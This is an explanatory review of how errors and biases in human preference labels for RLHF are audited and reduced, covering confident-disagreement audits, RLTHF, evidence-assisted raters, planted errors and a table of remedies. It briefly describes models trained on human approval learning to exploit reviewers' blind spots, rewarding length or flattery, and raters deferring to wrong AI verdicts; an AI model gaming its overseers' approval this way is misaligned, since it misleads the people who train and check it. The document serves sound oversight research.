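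Reviewing random cases also covers mistakes that the selection rule would never send for review. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) studied people who checked an AI's work on images. Marking the uncertain predictions drew effort towards them, and the paper warns that people may then check the confident ones too little. It adds that uncertainty estimates tend to be least reliable where uncertainty is highest, so the list of borderline cases may itself be partly wrong.

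### Finding human errors through confident disagreement

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, ran a similar audit on four public datasets whose labels recorded whether a text was factually consistent with its source. They drew 160 random examples from each dataset and had an ensemble of four language models relabel them. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then judged every example on which the ensemble and the original label disagreed, without seeing either label.

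The ensemble disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The experts sided with the ensemble in 28% to 62% of these disputes, so at least 6% to 21% of all original labels were wrong. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. Removing or reversing suspect labels in the training data improved the resulting models by up to 4%.

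These errors were found where the ensemble confidently disagreed with the raters, whereas a smallest-margin rule would have selected cases on which the ensemble was undecided. A developer who wants to expose bias may therefore need a different selection rule from one who wants to collect fewer labels. The model used for checking should also not be trained on labels from the raters under test, since a reward model trained that way will usually reproduce the mistakes those raters share.

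Nahum and colleagues treated a label as correct whenever the ensemble agreed with it. Any mistake that people and models both made stayed in the data, so the error rates they reported are minimums. Sending the experts a random sample of the agreed examples would have shown how many such mistakes there were.

### When the trusted source shares the blind spot

An audit measures the difference between raters and experts, so it misses any bias they share. If raters add 0.5 points for length and experts add 0.4, the audit will show a bonus of only 0.1. This is a realistic worry, since length strongly influenced the experienced lawyers in JudgmentBench. The problem is worse when the trusted labels come from the same workforce as the labels being audited. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers often test a reward model on held-out labels from the raters who trained it, so the test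 can't detect a bias those raters share.

Reference labels from AI models have their own weaknesses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems doing safety research, warns that shared training data may cause models to make the same errors. It also argues that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that holds for ordinary answers too, experts will be least reliable when judging answers from a model already trained heavily on human approval.

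Developers can test the experts by planting errors. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, mixed deliberate mistakes into the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with each item. The average agreement score was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct output. When a planted error was paired with a correct item, the experts scored the error lower 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels from experts like these would be a useful reference, but developers couldn't treat them as the truth. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors a system still makes after training.

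Edited pairs can reveal a bias even when no one knows which answer is right. If experts change their choice when the only edit is padding added to one answer, they are responding to length. The developer can show the same edited pairs to raters and experts to learn how much of the bias both groups share.

### RLTHF: sending people an AI's probable mistakes

RLTHF, the Microsoft method that needed only 6–7% of the human labels, is designed to find errors in an AI's labels. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the comparisons by how far the labelled winner's score exceeded the loser's. The reward model strongly agrees with the labels at the top of this ranking and disagrees with those at the bottom.

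They automatically reversed the labels at the very bottom of the ranking because the reward model contradicted them so strongly. In each round, people labelled the comparisons just above these, which made up 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. They then trained the next reward model on these human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from the more reliable part of the ranking. After six or seven rounds, they used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

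On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Each human label raised accuracy more than a label on a random comparison did, by a factor of 15.9 on HH-RLHF and 5.3 on TL;DR. The team also trained language models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the model before this training.

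| Labels used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results assume that people are right about the hard cases. Xu and colleagues hired no new raters. They trained a reward model on the datasets' original human labels and reversed the labels that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. They then used the edited labels both as the "human" verdicts and as the correct answers, so the simulated people never made a mistake.

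Xu and colleagues report that they did the editing because wrong human labels were mixed in with the hard cases their method sends to people, and the errors would have spread through later rounds. They expect real raters to make fewer mistakes with a lighter workload. A lighter workload may reduce careless errors, but it gives raters no obvious reason to stop preferring confident answers.

Many of the label changes were probably corrections, though editing could also have strengthened a shared bias. A reward model that has learned to prefer length tends to contradict labels that favor the shorter answer. But training on the edited labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR, according to a judge instructed to value concise answers.

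RLTHF gives hard-case labels unusual influence. By the sixth round on HH-RLHF, people had labelled 24% of the quarter of the data in use, and repeating those labels four times gave them more than half of the weight in training. The repetition seems necessary. In a test that started from a weaker AI labeller, five rounds without either the repetition or the removal of doubtful AI labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. If the people who label these cases are biased, the repetition will multiply their bias.

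Experts would be a safer choice for such influential labels. *OPV* (2025), a system that checks mathematical reasoning, judges each solution several times and sends experts the ones on which its verdicts agree least. The experts then mark where the error is. The paper dismisses random sampling as a waste of effort on cases the system already handles well. Selecting for disagreement is a reasonable way to choose training data, but an audit would still need some of those well-handled cases as a control.

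### Giving raters evidence or a verdict

Developers can also try to make ordinary raters more accurate on the cases they find hard. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of their fact-checking AI's output and compared the results on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. They ran ten versions of the experiment, each with a separate group of about 72 people. The 45% in the table is calculated from the other figures.

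| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when they were correct, but when they were wrong, raters did worse than they had without help. Adding the AI's stated confidence did not prevent this. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also led raters to repeat the AI's errors, which they made less often without help.

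The drop to 45% is worse for training than it looks, because adding more votes no longer helps once most raters follow the AI's mistake. The verdict has introduced a new systematic error that the raters share with the AI.

Raters relied too much on the AI even though they had read warnings that it could mislead them, and doubling their pay for accurate work did not stop this. In another version, raters saw the AI argue for both verdicts. This caused no over-reliance but also gave no benefit, perhaps because raters ignored the long texts.

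The team then collected more votes per sentence, with evidence as the only assistance. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining those verdicts with the AI's on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using the earlier unassisted verdicts and 87.7% for the AI alone.

Practice may explain much of the last two points, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later wave, more practised raters reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new raters may therefore have no effect on their accuracy, or lower it, a few months later.

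Other work on assisting evaluators gives reasons for caution. The final design in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier studies in which simple assistance had seemed to work. It concludes that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

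### A proposed audit for raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a bias that may come and go with working conditions. They suspect that raters under sustained strain, for example after long exposure to distressing material, start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same material could shift together. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much evidence as 48 independent raters.

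The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences change as their exposure grows, but outsiders don't have the records needed to run it. The proposed protocol therefore examines trained models instead. It uses 50 prompts each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics, and the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers all 200 prompts at least five times.

One measure is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V counts the sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R counts those that offer advice or resources. An answer with four affirming sentences and one piece of advice scores 2.5. If strained raters shaped the model, the ratio should be high on prompts about distress and close to 1 on neutral ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer who simply trained for warmth would raise the ratio by a similar amount on all prompts.

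Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. When the paper came out on September 30, 2026, its pilot study was still only planned. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to check whether the measures are reliable and vary between types of prompt. It could not show that raters' strain caused any difference, and GPT-4o, another AI model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training.

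A developer with access to raters could run a more direct test by giving them similar near-ties early and late in a shift. If strain moved their choices by 15 percentage points, as in the paper's illustration, about 170 verdicts from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The developer would also have to rule out ordinary tiredness, which could have a similar effect.

### Which error each remedy removes

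Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers need oversight beyond unaided ratings from non-experts. Different remedies address different errors, so the choice of remedy should depend on which errors an audit finds.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More votes | Random mistakes | Any bias that most raters share |
| Experts | Mistakes from missing knowledge | Preferences that experts share, such as for length |
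| More time | Skimming and unchecked claims | Errors that no amount of checking would reveal |
| Evidence without a verdict | Mistakes from missing facts | Preferences for style or agreement |
| Raters who did not write the prompt | Approval of answers that flatter the rater | Misconceptions that the rater and the user share |
| Reweighting | A bias that someone has measured | Unmeasured biases, and those that vary between cases |

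More votes still help on hard cases when some of the errors are random. In DeepMind's evidence experiment, a majority vote raised accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%.

Giving raters more time might reduce bias as well as carelessness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) suggests that raters may fall back on "longer is better" when they are tired or struggle to judge the content. If so, raters who have time to finish checking will need that shortcut less. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cautions that a thorough check may be impractical even when the necessary information exists. Developers might therefore have to reserve the extra time for audits and the most influential labels.

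The argument for having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers is mostly theoretical. Shah and colleagues think that egocentric bias, a tendency to judge things from one's own point of view, may explain why raters endorse answers that match their beliefs. If so, a rater who didn't write the prompt should be less vulnerable to flattery. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy directly. Its drawback is that the person who wrote a prompt usually knows best what they were asking for.

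Reweighting means correcting the labels, or the model fitted to them, for a known bias. A developer can fit a reward model with separate terms for quality and style, then leave out the style term when scoring answers. A plainer answer of higher quality then scores higher, even where the other answer's style bonus had cancelled its lead. The bias-adjusted selection rule for AI judges relies on a similar separation.

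This works only if the developer knows the size of the bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that people's feedback on tasks they struggle to judge will typically be biased in unknown ways, which makes the bias hard to model. An audit can measure it, but should report hard and easy cases separately. If raters add 1 point for style on hard cases and 0.2 on easy ones, subtracting 0.5 everywhere still leaves style over-rewarded by 0.5 points on the hard cases and penalises it by 0.3 on the easy ones.

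Developers can also give less weight to certain raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts were better. A rater who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so filtering by consistency would keep that rater and give the bias more weight.
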